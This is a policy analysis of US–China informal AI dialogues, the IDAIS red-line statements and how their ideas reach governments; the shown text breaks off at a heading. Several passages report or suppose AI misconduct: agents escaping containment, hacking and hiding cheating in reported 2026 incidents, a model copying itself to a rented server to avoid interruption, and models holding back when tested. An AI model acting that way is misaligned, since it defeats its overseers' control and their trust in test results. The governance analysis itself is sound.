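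Bucknall and colleagues ask whether joint research would make AI in general more capable, help a rival in particular, expose other secrets or give someone a chance to do harm. They judge that two of the easier areas for rivals to work on together are verification research, meaning ways to check claims about AI systems and data centres, and common protocols, such as a shared definition of an AI incident. They consider shared computing infrastructure and joint evaluations harder.

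A country that helps design a verification tool could hide a flaw in it and use the flaw to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find the flaws.

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons. Human feedback, which is used to make AI systems safe, is harder to separate from the systems themselves.

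Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, suggests as a rule of thumb that if a technique made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. The principle seems right, but nobody can measure whether a model is 25 per cent safer, and the 2 per cent could matter a great deal if it gave a rival something it lacked. The risk of sharing also depends on what the listeners already know. Explaining the basics of human feedback reveals nothing new, because developers published them years ago. Where the details are too risky to share, Sheehan would discuss broader approaches to testing instead.

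### Where American and Chinese documents agree

A topic that is safe to discuss can still be unproductive if the two sides have too little in common. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in documents that each country had written mainly for its own audience.

Researchers collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards and company papers. They read them line by line in the original languages and labelled 430 passages by the risk or governance method they dealt with. The labels came from AGORA, a Georgetown University project that catalogues AI rules. Two researchers then separately rated the overlap between the two countries' documents on each subject and settled their disagreements by discussion.

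| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | Users lack information about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing different groups together |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; evaluations; adversarial testing |
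| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

The documents overlap more on risks than on what to do about them. Some of the overlap is on goals hardly anyone opposes, such as making systems reliable. A "moderate" rating can also hide a large difference. A safety test from a Chinese state-linked think tank put hazardous chemicals in the same category of forbidden content as gambling and pornography, whereas President Biden's 2023 order on AI called for evaluating how much AI would help someone build a weapon compared with what the internet already offers. Two delegates could both support testing for chemical risks but have quite different tests in mind.

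The ratings depend on the researchers' judgement, and the study did not formally measure how consistently they labelled passages. The American evidence is also narrow, with 161 of the 189 passages coming from nine executive-branch documents. Many are from Biden's order, which the Trump administration has since rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the areas of agreement are not necessarily those where dialogue would be most valuable.

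Bucknall and colleagues would leave tests of abilities relevant to national security to governments. Standards bodies could discuss the safety of commercial products, and Track 2 could take up newer ideas, such as registering models or using AI to test other AI. This fits well with Guest and Williams's advice not to share tests of offensive abilities, but the two papers are not fully independent. Guest commented on the study, and Saad Siddiqui, its joint lead author with Bucknall, contributed to the earlier brief.

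### What cyber and biological risks changed by 2026

The 2024 advice now needs some revision. The safer topics, according to Guest and Williams, included the technical details of testing whether a model can evade control, for example by copying itself to a server its developer doesn't control. A model may have to break into the server to do that, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. Since a test for escape can also test for hacking, its details probably belong with the riskier topics. The 2024 brief had already warned that such tests might help people build more capable AI agents.

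The former officials in Jay Kimmel's survey were hopeful about official talks on security holes in open-source software. Experts in unofficial talks could safely discuss how to report a hole to the people who maintain the software, and how long to wait before making it public. They should not exchange lists of unrepaired holes, because attackers could use them.

CGSR (2026) reports in a workshop summary that the combination of AI and biology went from a "boutique issue" to "center stage" in two years. The topics that are safe to discuss have changed less. In April 2024, according to NTI, American and Chinese experts discussed practical approaches to governing dual-use research. They could do so again, and could also compare rules for companies that sell synthetic DNA. Founders Pledge points out that strict screening in one country achieves little if terrorists can order from a supplier in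 another. But participants should not reveal which sequences get past the screening.

Sheehan thinks that sharing approaches to testing whether a model can discover new pathogens could be one of the most valuable results of US–China engagement. This comes close to what Guest and Williams advised against. The danger is that a full set of the correct answers used to mark the model could serve as instructions. Unofficial experts could discuss how often to test and what result should stop a release without seeing the questions. Sheehan would use Track 2 only for less sensitive exchanges.

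Loss of control may also be easier to discuss now. Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern about models evading human oversight in the Chinese documents from 2024, but far more in the American ones. By September 2026, China's official safety framework included a warning about AI systems that help improve themselves.

### Delegates who report home

Some participants who brief their governments after a meeting may attend mainly to gather intelligence. One person told Founders Pledge that some dialogues are "stacked with collectors" from China's Ministry of State Security and other bodies. Americans also report to their government. DefenseScoop reported that the American team discussed its plans with Pentagon officials before the 2024 meeting in Thailand and intended to discuss the results with them afterwards.

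A former senior US official in that dialogue was sure that someone at every meeting was assigned to collect information on the Americans, and did not mind. "We actually want to impart information," the official said, adding that it would travel faster through Chinese intelligence. Collectors can also learn from things nobody says, such as who defers to whom or whether a delegation treats its safety experts with respect. Founders Pledge welcomes reassurance passed on this way but does not want to help anyone obtain secrets. A convener can't separate the two, because the same intelligence report can contain both a reassurance and something an engineer let slip.

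The Soviet biological weapons programme shows why reassurance can matter. After the United States renounced biological weapons and signed the convention banning them, Soviet leaders apparently suspected a trick. Ken Alibek, who defected from the programme, wrote that the Soviets were sure the Americans were continuing offensive work, though Soviet intelligence had found no concrete evidence of it. The Soviet Union then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Founders Pledge suggests that more contact between experts might have prevented this. It might have, but officials who distrusted the treaty could also have distrusted reassurances from American scientists.

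Founders Pledge cites a Reuters report that Chinese delegates to the Pacific Forum's nuclear dialogue said China would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan, but warns against taking such claims at face value. Some caution is reasonable, because a government planning such threats would have good reason to say the same thing.

### False claims and influence operations

A delegate can also lie about what his country has. Missy Cummings, quoted by Founders Pledge, has warned that exaggerated claims about AI could lead other countries to spend heavily trying to copy something that may be impossible. Such claims are hard to check in conversation, particularly when a delegate only hints at a secret project. Satellite images can be used to count missile silos and may show the data centre where a model runs, but they can't show what the model can do.

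It isn't clear whether dialogues cause more of these mistakes than they correct. Security agencies often assume the worst about a rival, so Guest and Williams guess that governments with too little information will overestimate rivals more often than they underestimate them. But they note that ChatGPT seems to have surprised many governments, which suggests that people can underestimate AI too.

An influence operation tries to change what the other side wants, and may not need to tell any lies. During the Cold War, the Soviet KGB and the East German Stasi secretly put money and agents into Western peace movements to advance Soviet aims, partly through citizen diplomacy. The KGB's operation was called MARS and the Stasi's was called *Friedenskampf*, or "struggle for peace". Founders Pledge draws this history from Thomas Rid's book *Active Measures*. This history does not show that Moscow controlled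 the movements or that they were wrong about nuclear weapons, and most of their members presumably had their own reasons to fear a war.

A dialogue offers a government fewer people to influence than a peace movement does, but they are closer to decision-makers. In AI, the obvious aim would be to persuade a rival to slow down while one's own side kept going. When American executives called for a slower pace in 2026, Chinese state media suspected them of something similar. There seems to be no public case of a government using an AI dialogue in this way.

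Suspicion of foreign manipulation can damage a dialogue even when there is none. A Reagan administration official described officials of the Pugwash conferences as "an unwitting tool of the Kremlin, if not worse". Participants in an AI dialogue could face the same charge at home if they came back in favour of slowing AI development.

### Which precautions have evidence behind them

Founders Pledge recommends several precautions. Nobody seems to have tested whether any of them makes an AI dialogue safer, but some have more support than others.

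| Precaution | What it is meant to prevent | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Briefing participants beforehand | Careless talk | Practitioners' advice |
| Debriefing them afterwards | False impressions | Practitioners' advice |
| Checking claims against other evidence | Belief in false claims | A good record in arms control, but none yet in AI dialogues |
| Agreeing on forbidden topics | Leaks | Careful argument, with some historical parallels |

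In a briefing, the convener reminds participants that their counterparts may have more than one role and may pass on everything they hear. In a debriefing, which practitioners call a "hotwash", the participants compare notes and discuss which claims to doubt. They should probably write down their impressions first, because otherwise one confident person could convince everyone else. Conveners should also find out who is behind the money they accept. Such checks might have exposed some of the KGB's and Stasi's support for peace groups.

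Checking claims has the best evidence behind it because governments have relied on it for decades. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries flew over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution, and the country below could inspect the aircraft first. A professor at a dialogue can't inspect a data centre, but she can ask how she could verify a claim. If she gets no good answer, she can say so when she briefs her government. Government analysts may be able to compare the claim with chip purchases. Conveners could compare it with what delegates said at other dialogues, although Founders Pledge says that conveners currently coordinate very little.

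Sheehan argues that when officials say they take a risk seriously, detailed discussion in the meeting often shows whether they have really thought about it. This tests their understanding but not their intentions, since a government can understand a danger well and still ignore it.

Forbidding topics is the most direct protection against leaks, and conveners can use the work of Guest and Williams as a reasoned starting point for the list. But changing the list can also reveal information. If a delegation asks to remove biology from the agenda halfway through a series of dialogues, the others may suspect that its country has made a breakthrough.

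## Joint statements by scientists as drafts of norms

Most of what people say in informal dialogues stays private, but some groups publish a statement under their own names. Officials who did not attend can quote the statement or copy it into a law. The best-known series of such statements on AI comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where Chinese and Western scientists meet for a few days and try to agree on a text.

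Four scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu who is now at Tsinghua. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that takes no money from AI companies, supports the series.

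### Four meetings

| Meeting | Local partner | Subject of the statement | Officials and executives the scientists met |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | None reported | The need for coordinated work on safety research and governance | None reported |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Five red lines | Senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI |
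| Venice, September 2024 | Berggruen Institute | How to stop developers from crossing the red lines | Policymakers and former heads of state, including Mary Robinson of Ireland |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Lab | AI systems that deceive people | Senior Chinese officials and technology executives |

In Beijing the scientists finished their text on the first day and presented it to officials and executives on the second. The organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), reports that officials "expressed enthusiasm". It doesn't name the officials or say which red lines they liked, and organisers have an obvious reason to report a warm reception.

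About 20 people signed the first statement, 25 the second and 33 the third, and eleven signed all three. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, joined the signatories with the Beijing statement. Zhang Peng, who runs the Chinese developer Zhipu, and ByteDance's head of research also signed it. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the Venice statement, as did Ong Chen Hui, a senior official at the Singapore agency that regulates media and develops the technology industry. If Ong attended the Venice meeting, it was Track 1.5, although people usually describe the series as Track 2.

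The Shanghai statement responded to growing evidence that some AI systems already undermine their developers' attempts to control them. Its signatories asked governments to require safety evaluations before release and monitoring afterwards. They also wanted red lines that outsiders could verify, an international body to coordinate the checking, and more work on systems that are safe by design.

### The Beijing red lines

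IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five prohibitions, which the signatories describe as an incomplete list:

1. No AI system should be able to make copies of itself, or improve itself, without "explicit human approval and assistance". The ban covers exact copies and also new systems of similar or greater ability.
2. No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
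3. No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
4. No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
5. No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it is likely or able to cross the other lines.

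The bans on replication, cyberattacks and deception prohibit an ability, so a model could break them without ever having misbehaved. The ban on power seeking covers only behavior. The weapons ban depends on how much a model adds to what its user could already do, which is hard to measure because users differ so much. The other bans depend on the deception ban, since testing for the other dangers is not much use if the model can fool the testers.

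The signatories also proposed a way to enforce the list. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds and adopt similar national rules. International auditors would check those rules, and countries that fell short would lose access to global markets. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines. Developers and government funders would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

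### What Venice added

Six months later, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) made three proposals for how governments could apply the red lines.

Under the emergency preparedness proposal, national AI safety authorities would register powerful models, report incidents to each other and agree on contingency plans. They would also set "tripwires", events or test results that trigger a response decided in advance. An international body would bring these authorities together and make sure each country took a minimum set of precautions.

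The safety assurance framework is aimed at developers. Governments would set early-warning thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model might be close to a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing. Developers of models above them would have to submit a safety case, which the signatories define as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent auditors would check the safety case, and monitoring would continue after release. A system could also shut itself down if someone used it in conditions that the safety case didn't cover.

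The third proposal was for research on verification, so that governments could check the claims that developers, and eventually other governments, make about their systems. Methods might include outside audits, tamper-resistant software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. The signatories wanted many governments and philanthropists to pay for the research, so that no single country controlled the results.

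The Venice text is much more detailed than the Beijing one about who should do what, but weaker in places. The demand for a third of research budgets became a call for funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending. The signatories also wrote that scientists still needed to build more consensus on what the red lines should be. This is notable because the group had published five red lines in March, but it may just mean that most other scientists had not yet agreed to them.

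### Autonomous replication as a test case

If the ban on self-replication is going to work as a norm, people need to know what it forbids, how they would notice a breach and who would decide that one had happened. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that replication is easier to define than power seeking because it involves identifiable actions. This seems right, but even here there are difficult cases:

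- A cloud service automatically starts ten more copies of a chatbot when traffic rises, under a rule an engineer wrote months ago.
- An engineer tells an AI agent to train a better version of itself over the weekend and doesn't look at it again until Monday.
- An agent working on something else copies itself to a rented server so that nobody can interrupt it.
- A model could do the same but has never tried.

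The copies on the rented server clearly breach the Beijing text. The chatbot is probably allowed, if approving a general rule counts as approving each copy. The weekend project has a human's approval but hardly any human assistance, and the text requires both. The model that has never tried to replicate also breaches the text, which forbids being *able* to replicate.

Later versions of the ban would treat these cases differently. The article on the OECD site describes the line as a system copying or improving itself without human approval, which covers only the act and leaves out assistance. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign, gives as an example a ban on systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". This wording bans the ability again but permits small improvements. A government that wanted to adopt the red line on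 replication would first have to choose among these versions.

Testers can check whether a model can copy itself by giving it a server, some money and a chance to get at its own weights, and seeing whether a working copy appears. A working copy proves the ability, but failure to make one is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it. A model that never copies itself in 300 independent trials could still have a true success rate of 1 per cent, because a model with that rate would fail 300 times in a row about 5 per cent of the time. At that rate, it would make about 100 copies if it had 10,000 similar chances after release. Users may also try much harder than the testers did to make it misbehave, and models are increasingly aware when someone is studying them, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview about a safety report that Bengio chairs. A model that knows it is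 being tested might hold back.

After release, the main evidence would be something in the developer's own records, such as a large unexplained data transfer. An open-weight model would not leave even this, because it could download its weights from a public site.

The Beijing and Venice texts make national regulators the judges, with help from independent experts, and put the burden of proof on the developer. On whether developers could prove that a current language model won't cross a given red line, the article on the OECD site answers, "Probably they cannot", because nobody understands the inner workings well enough and because models that learn by imitating people can pick up something like a wish to survive. The article still favors setting the requirement now, since a nuclear operator must prove an extremely low chance of failure whether or not it yet knows how to build such a plant.

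The argument is consistent, but it makes the red line far more demanding than it first appears. A regulator who applied it literally could not allow any of today's most capable models on the market. I expect governments would accept something weaker, such as a rule that independent testers must have tried to make the model replicate for a fixed period and failed. Developers could comply with that rule, but passing the test would not prove much about a model that was hiding its abilities.

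When AI agents appeared to breach the Beijing lines on cyberattacks and deception in the summer of 2026, no regulator or court had the task of deciding whether they had. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* describes the agents as escaping containment, launching coordinated cyberattacks and changing their answers to hide that they had cheated. But the line on cyberattacks requires "serious financial losses or equivalent harm", and the line on deception requires that the system mislead people "consistently".

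### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus of 2025 came out of a conference that Singapore's government backed. Participants agreed on which safety problems researchers should work on, and grouped them into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. They did not try to agree on what developers or governments must do.

This made it easier for competitors to take part. OpenAI's head of safety systems was at the conference, for example, whereas the signatories of the first three IDAIS statements seem to include nobody from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Someone who wants to sell a model and someone who wants to ban it can agree that testers need better methods. A company's employee also takes little risk by endorsing research, but a red line might ban her employer's next product.

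The participants did discuss red lines. The article on the OECD site quotes the Singapore Consensus as stressing the importance of "technical 'red lines' or 'risk thresholds'". People who would probably have disagreed about where to draw the lines could therefore agree that researchers should work on drawing them. The drawback is that nobody can violate a research priority. If a developer releases a dangerous model, other people can't cite the Singapore Consensus to show that it broke a norm, though they might be able to cite the Beijing statement.

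### Adoption and resemblance

The Global Call reuses the Beijing text most clearly. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched it in September 2025. It asked governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The campaign cites the Beijing statement as evidence of a scientific consensus. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed the call.

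However, the Global Call was not independent of IDAIS, since all four IDAIS conveners signed it, as did at least eight other IDAIS signatories, including Hinton. The campaign also endorses no specific red line and leaves the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. Perhaps it could not otherwise have attracted twelve times as many signatories as the five prohibitions in Beijing, which 25 people signed.

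Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the Beijing statement in March 2024, and two months later Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the safety commitments at the Seoul summit. Under its new name, Z.ai, it has also signed the Global Call. The Beijing meeting may have persuaded Zhang, or he may have attended because he already agreed. ByteDance's head of research also signed the Beijing statement, but ByteDance did not sign the Seoul commitments.

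The companies at Seoul promised to define thresholds at which a risk would be "intolerable", and ministers from 27 countries and the European Union made a similar promise. Both promises resemble the Beijing statement and came soon after it. But some developers had already published thresholds of their own, and the Venice signatories say their framework builds on those voluntary policies. Some of the shared language therefore seems to have passed from companies to scientists.

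Ya-Qin Zhang makes the largest claim for IDAIS's influence. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), he says that many governments, "including China", have used the statements as a reference when writing policies and regulations. He is in a position to know, but he helped to found the series and doesn't name a regulation. A possible influence through the Shanghai AI Lab is easier to trace. Two of its researchers signed the Venice statement, and the lab co-hosted the 2025 meeting and helped to write the framework behind DeepSeek's red-line categories. This overlap doesn't show that the categories came from IDAIS, because almost every such list includes cyberattacks and biological weapons.

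The best-known official agreement in this area, between Biden and Xi on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, shows no obvious influence from the Beijing list, which doesn't mention nuclear command.

In September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", with signatories from 21 countries and the European Commission (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). They asked for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, support verification and bring governments together when AI systems cross certain thresholds (Hindustan Times, 2026, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*). The call reads much like a short version of the Venice statement. The leaders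 cited warnings from scientists and technology executives, but also the year's incidents, and by then they could have found each of these ideas in many places.

Unusual wording is better evidence of copying than shared concerns are. If a law required "explicit human approval and assistance" before an AI system could copy itself, its drafters would almost certainly have read the Beijing statement. The phrase "loss of control" would be weaker evidence because they could have taken it from many other sources.

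### The deadline at the end of 2026

The Global Call's organisers had a plan for reaching an agreement in time. Governments could endorse the first red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026. The UN's new scientific panel on AI could publish a brief on which lines were clear and verifiable, and the UN's dialogue in Geneva in July could define a set of them. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would welcome the lines and invite negotiations, or ministers from a group of willing countries would start negotiating a treaty.

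Little of this happened. Bengio told Transformer before the India summit that he expected no treaties from it, though he thought such events helped countries to coordinate informally. The campaign held a workshop in Delhi during the summit, but its own account of its progress lists no governments that endorsed red lines there. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, who both signed the Global Call, co-chair the UN panel, but its first report makes no policy recommendations because, according to Brookings, they thought these would politicise its evidence. Before its next report, the panel plans briefs on the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work.

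The leaders' call in September came closest to a statement by willing countries. It didn't open negotiations or specify which thresholds should count, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. In November, France announced its own text, which seven companies signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. They committed to disclosing known risks and planning ways to interrupt their models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement included neither a timetable nor penalties.

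Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on November 23, about five weeks before the deadline, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks. His request effectively moves the target to late 2027 and also changes it, since a framework for managing risks need not forbid anything.

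By mid-2026 the campaign had engaged with diplomats from more than 20 countries and held six workshops. It reports that the same six concerns emerged "independently" at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. I doubt the concerns emerged very independently, because the campaign arranged all the workshops. But the list suggests that a wider group has different priorities, because autonomous weapons and children's safety are not among the Beijing red lines.

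Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests a more general reason for the delay, which is that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis. Events in 2026 fit this fairly well, since the leaders' call and the French text both followed the summer's hacking incidents. If so, a scientists' statement may be most useful as a considered draft that is ready when a crisis makes officials want one.

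### Objections to the statements

One complaint is that a self-selected group can't speak for scientists in general. IDAIS publishes "consensus statements", but the organisers choose whom to invite, and people who think the dangers are exaggerated are unlikely to come. Even if only 5 per cent of 1,000 leading researchers supported the Beijing red lines, that would be 50 people, twice the number who signed.

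In October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, called for an international body to oversee how developers contain AI systems with advanced hacking skills. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the statement. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports his view that the recent incidents were mostly engineering failures rather than signs of an existential risk.

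The IDAIS statements are better evidence for a narrower claim, that some prominent people in both China and the West support the same restrictions. This matters to a government that assumes its rival would never consider such restrictions. The number of others who agree is less important here. It would still help if the organisers called the texts joint statements and said how they chose the participants.

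Publicity may also make people less flexible. A scientist who has signed a red line in public may find it embarrassing to admit later that the wording was wrong, and an official may be reluctant to adopt an idea that newspapers already associate with a campaign. IDAIS reduces the problem by publishing only the result of its private discussions. The Beijing signatories also promised to add to their list at later meetings, but adding a line is much easier than withdrawing one. There seems to be little evidence on whether signing has made anyone more stubborn.

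Vague wording is a more serious problem. People can sign the same sentence containing "unduly", "substantially" or "serious" while imagining different rules. Companies have a similar difficulty with their own thresholds. The Korea Times opinion article *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) notes that nine of the twelve leading developers have set a level at which a model needs extra caution, but have no common benchmark.

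The article on the OECD site suggests identifying clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, then working through the cases in between until little doubt remains. The signatories could start this themselves, with a convener giving each of them the same twenty cases, like the chatbot and the weekend project above, and asking which ones cross the line. If nearly everyone gave the same answers, officials could have more confidence in the text. Otherwise, the group could discuss the disputed cases at its next meeting.

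### Who is missing, and the UN dialogue

The signatories of the IDAIS statements work mainly in China, North America, Britain, Singapore and the European Union. None of their listed institutions is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, although the red lines would apply there too. The proposal to make market access depend on passing an international audit could be especially hard on countries that had no part in writing the standards. Civil society is represented mostly by Western organisations that already work on AI risk.

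The usual defence of a small group is that most frontier developers are in the United States and China, so agreement has to begin there. A small group can also discuss technical details that a large one can't. Both points are reasonable, but they justify a small meeting better than they justify a "global" rule that comes out of it. Some evidence suggests people would trust a broader group more. Experts surveyed for *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a report by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, considered researchers and civil society the most trustworthy participants in AI governance and companies the least. They also thought researchers and civil society lacked the influence to affect outcomes.

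The Global Call is somewhat broader than IDAIS. Its signatories include former presidents of Colombia and Peru and organisations from countries such as Nigeria, Bangladesh and the Gambia. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is much broader, since every country can take part, but it is official and so doesn't replace an informal dialogue. Its first session, in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, was the first meeting of all UN members devoted to governing AI, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Companies, academics and civil society also attended, and the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand.

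Including more people changed the priorities. In those consultations, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning helping countries acquire the skills and equipment to develop and use AI. Most other groups put safety first. Participants at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados in November raised the same concern and proposed regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power. Guterres has proposed a global fund for capacity-building, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). A government that can't test a model has little reason to care where scientists draw the thresholds, so some of this help may be needed before red lines matter much outside a few countries.

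Including every government leaves less time for detail. If each of the 193 member states spoke for five minutes, the speeches would take about 16 hours, most of a two-day meeting. Some participants in the Brookings forum called Geneva the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to influence how the world governs AI, while others found the discussion abstract. The General Assembly set up the dialogue to discuss cooperation and share good practice, as the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* describes, and did not ask it to negotiate rules.

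Guterres told the Security Council in November that governments should use the dialogue and the scientific panel to agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to verify risks, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. A small group of scientists could draft the thresholds, and the UN's members could then amend them. They would have to work quickly, because the dialogue's current mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

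## How ideas reach the people who can adopt them

Most informal dialogues publish little, so somebody has to carry their ideas to people who can act on them. John Burton ran some of the first workshops for countries in conflict in the 1960s. According to Carson (2012), in *Track Two Diplomacy Transfer in the Middle East Peace Process*, he thought the ideas would move into official negotiations on their own, because his participants were close to decision-makers and the solutions would be obvious. Practitioners took about a decade to realise that they had to plan how to pass the ideas on.

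### What transfer means

Transfer is the movement of ideas, information or people from an informal dialogue into official decision-making. Ronald Fisher, who studies such dialogues, counts "effects", such as a change in a participant's attitude, and "outcomes", such as a framework for negotiations, as transfer. Other scholars also count "downward" transfer to public opinion. Ideas can move sideways too, into another informal dialogue that may have better connections. With AI, company managers can adopt ideas, as governments can, so they are also worth briefing.

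*Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking* (Paffenholz and Hashem, 2022) is the most detailed study. It draws on interviews with 31 people involved in peace efforts in Yemen and Syria, two workshops and earlier research. It lists 17 things that people could transfer, 11 types of recipients and 36 ways to transfer them. Eight of the 17 things, including a draft peace agreement and a draft constitution, came up only in the academic literature. The people working on Yemen and Syria talked about softer things, such as research and policy recommendations. They may have thought that they had too little influence for anything more, or that it was too early for a draft agreement.

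Herbert Kelman, a Harvard psychologist who brought Israelis and Palestinians together for unofficial meetings, thought such meetings could contribute three things to official negotiations: people who might later join them, ideas the negotiators could use, and a political climate that makes negotiating possible. An agreement to report AI incidents might need all three. Somebody in each government would have to understand the subject, the two sides would need a definition of an incident, and politicians would have to be able to share a report with a rival without losing their jobs.

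### Five routes

Ideas probably reach the people who can adopt them mostly through briefings and readouts. In Carnegie Corporation's *Q&A* (2016), Randa Slim explains that her team briefs officials after each meeting of its Middle East dialogue. The team also consults them in several capitals between meetings, to share the recommendations and learn how governments see events.

A briefing works better if an official has asked for it. One convener told Paffenholz and Hashem that the UN envoy for Yemen sometimes asked for a meeting on a question his office was working on. The office sent an observer to meetings outside Yemen and always received a report. By contrast, a group of Syrian experts met twice and gave anonymous recommendations to the UN envoy for Syria, who passed them to the government and the opposition. One expert guessed that the government had "binned" the recommendations, but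 nobody ever told the group what had happened to them.

Participants can also take what they have learned into government, where they can call a foreign expert they remember as worth listening to. Founders Pledge thinks dialogue participants will be in demand because few people in Western governments understand AI, and fewer still understand both AI and China. Henry Kissinger attended several Pugwash meetings before he became US national security adviser in 1969. But conveners can't know which of their guests will get jobs in government, or when. People also move in the other direction. Sarah Beran, who handled China policy at the National Security Council, was about to become president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations when NPR interviewed her in September 2026.

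Trial balloons mainly show how the other side reacts. People on the official side can also float ideas through unofficial contacts. Someone involved in the official efforts to end the war in Yemen told Paffenholz and Hashem that Saudi and Emirati officials could be very hard to engage, but that it was possible to discuss security with think tanks and universities in those countries, knowing that their governments would be paying attention. This person admitted that such talks did not necessarily change minds, but called them a way of "floating possibilities" and gauging the governments' reactions.

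Negotiators may also adopt a text or a technical solution from unofficial talks. Founders Pledge says that participants in such talks sometimes help to draft agreements, which officials then refine. Slim credits three or four years of unofficial talks inside Lebanon with most of the ideas in the Taif Agreement of 1989, which helped to end the country's civil war. She lived through the war and studied these efforts, but she doesn't trace particular clauses to the talks, and she warns against exaggerated claims for unofficial talks in general. Copied wording is easier to trace. Paffenholz and Hashem report that a UN Security Council statement on Syria in August 2015 used language from women leaders calling for women to take part in a political settlement.

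Finally, participants can publicly pressure governments. Founders Pledge suggests that a joint statement may apply more pressure than a private briefing. If experts from both countries sign it, officials may also worry less that one side is trying to trick the other into slowing down. But people may dismiss an idea as foreign once they know it came from an international meeting. Conveners therefore have to decide whether publicity will help before they brief officials, because they can't undo the publicity later.

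### Doing officials' work for them

Founders Pledge calls some of this work a "diplomatic subsidy", meaning that outsiders do work that officials lack the time or expertise to do. The term comes from a theory of lobbying, which holds that lobbyists often do research for legislators who already agree with them. This makes it easier for the legislators to achieve their goals without changing what those goals are.

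An official who wants an agreement on reporting AI incidents may have no time to compare American and Chinese definitions of an incident. If a dialogue has already produced a paper with that comparison and a compromise wording, she can start negotiating much sooner. An official who opposes the agreement will ignore the paper. Only governments can decide whether to let a rival inspect a data centre, so for AI it seems too strong to say, as some practitioners do, that official talks are merely a discussion of "administrative details" once unofficial talks have solved the problem.

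Founders Pledge argues that outside help should improve government decisions by adding expertise, time to think and a wider range of opinions. It also warns that a dialogue can favor one group of experts over the rest of their field. This risk is greatest when the help is most useful, because an official who has no time to write an analysis probably has no time to check one. A dialogue full of people worried about losing control of AI might give a ministry a good draft rule on self-replication and nothing on surveillance. If the ministry then hires someone who understands the draft, it will probably hire one of the people who wrote it.

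Founders Pledge recommends that funders support a range of viewpoints unless they have high confidence in a particular community. This exception is broad because funders usually have confidence in the experts they fund. Founders Pledge also reports that some dialogues seem to lean slightly liberal and suggests inviting more conservatives, which would help a dialogue continue after a change of administration. It could also matter for a treaty, because Republican presidents have found it easier to get treaties through the US Senate.

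### How US officials tested terms for military talks

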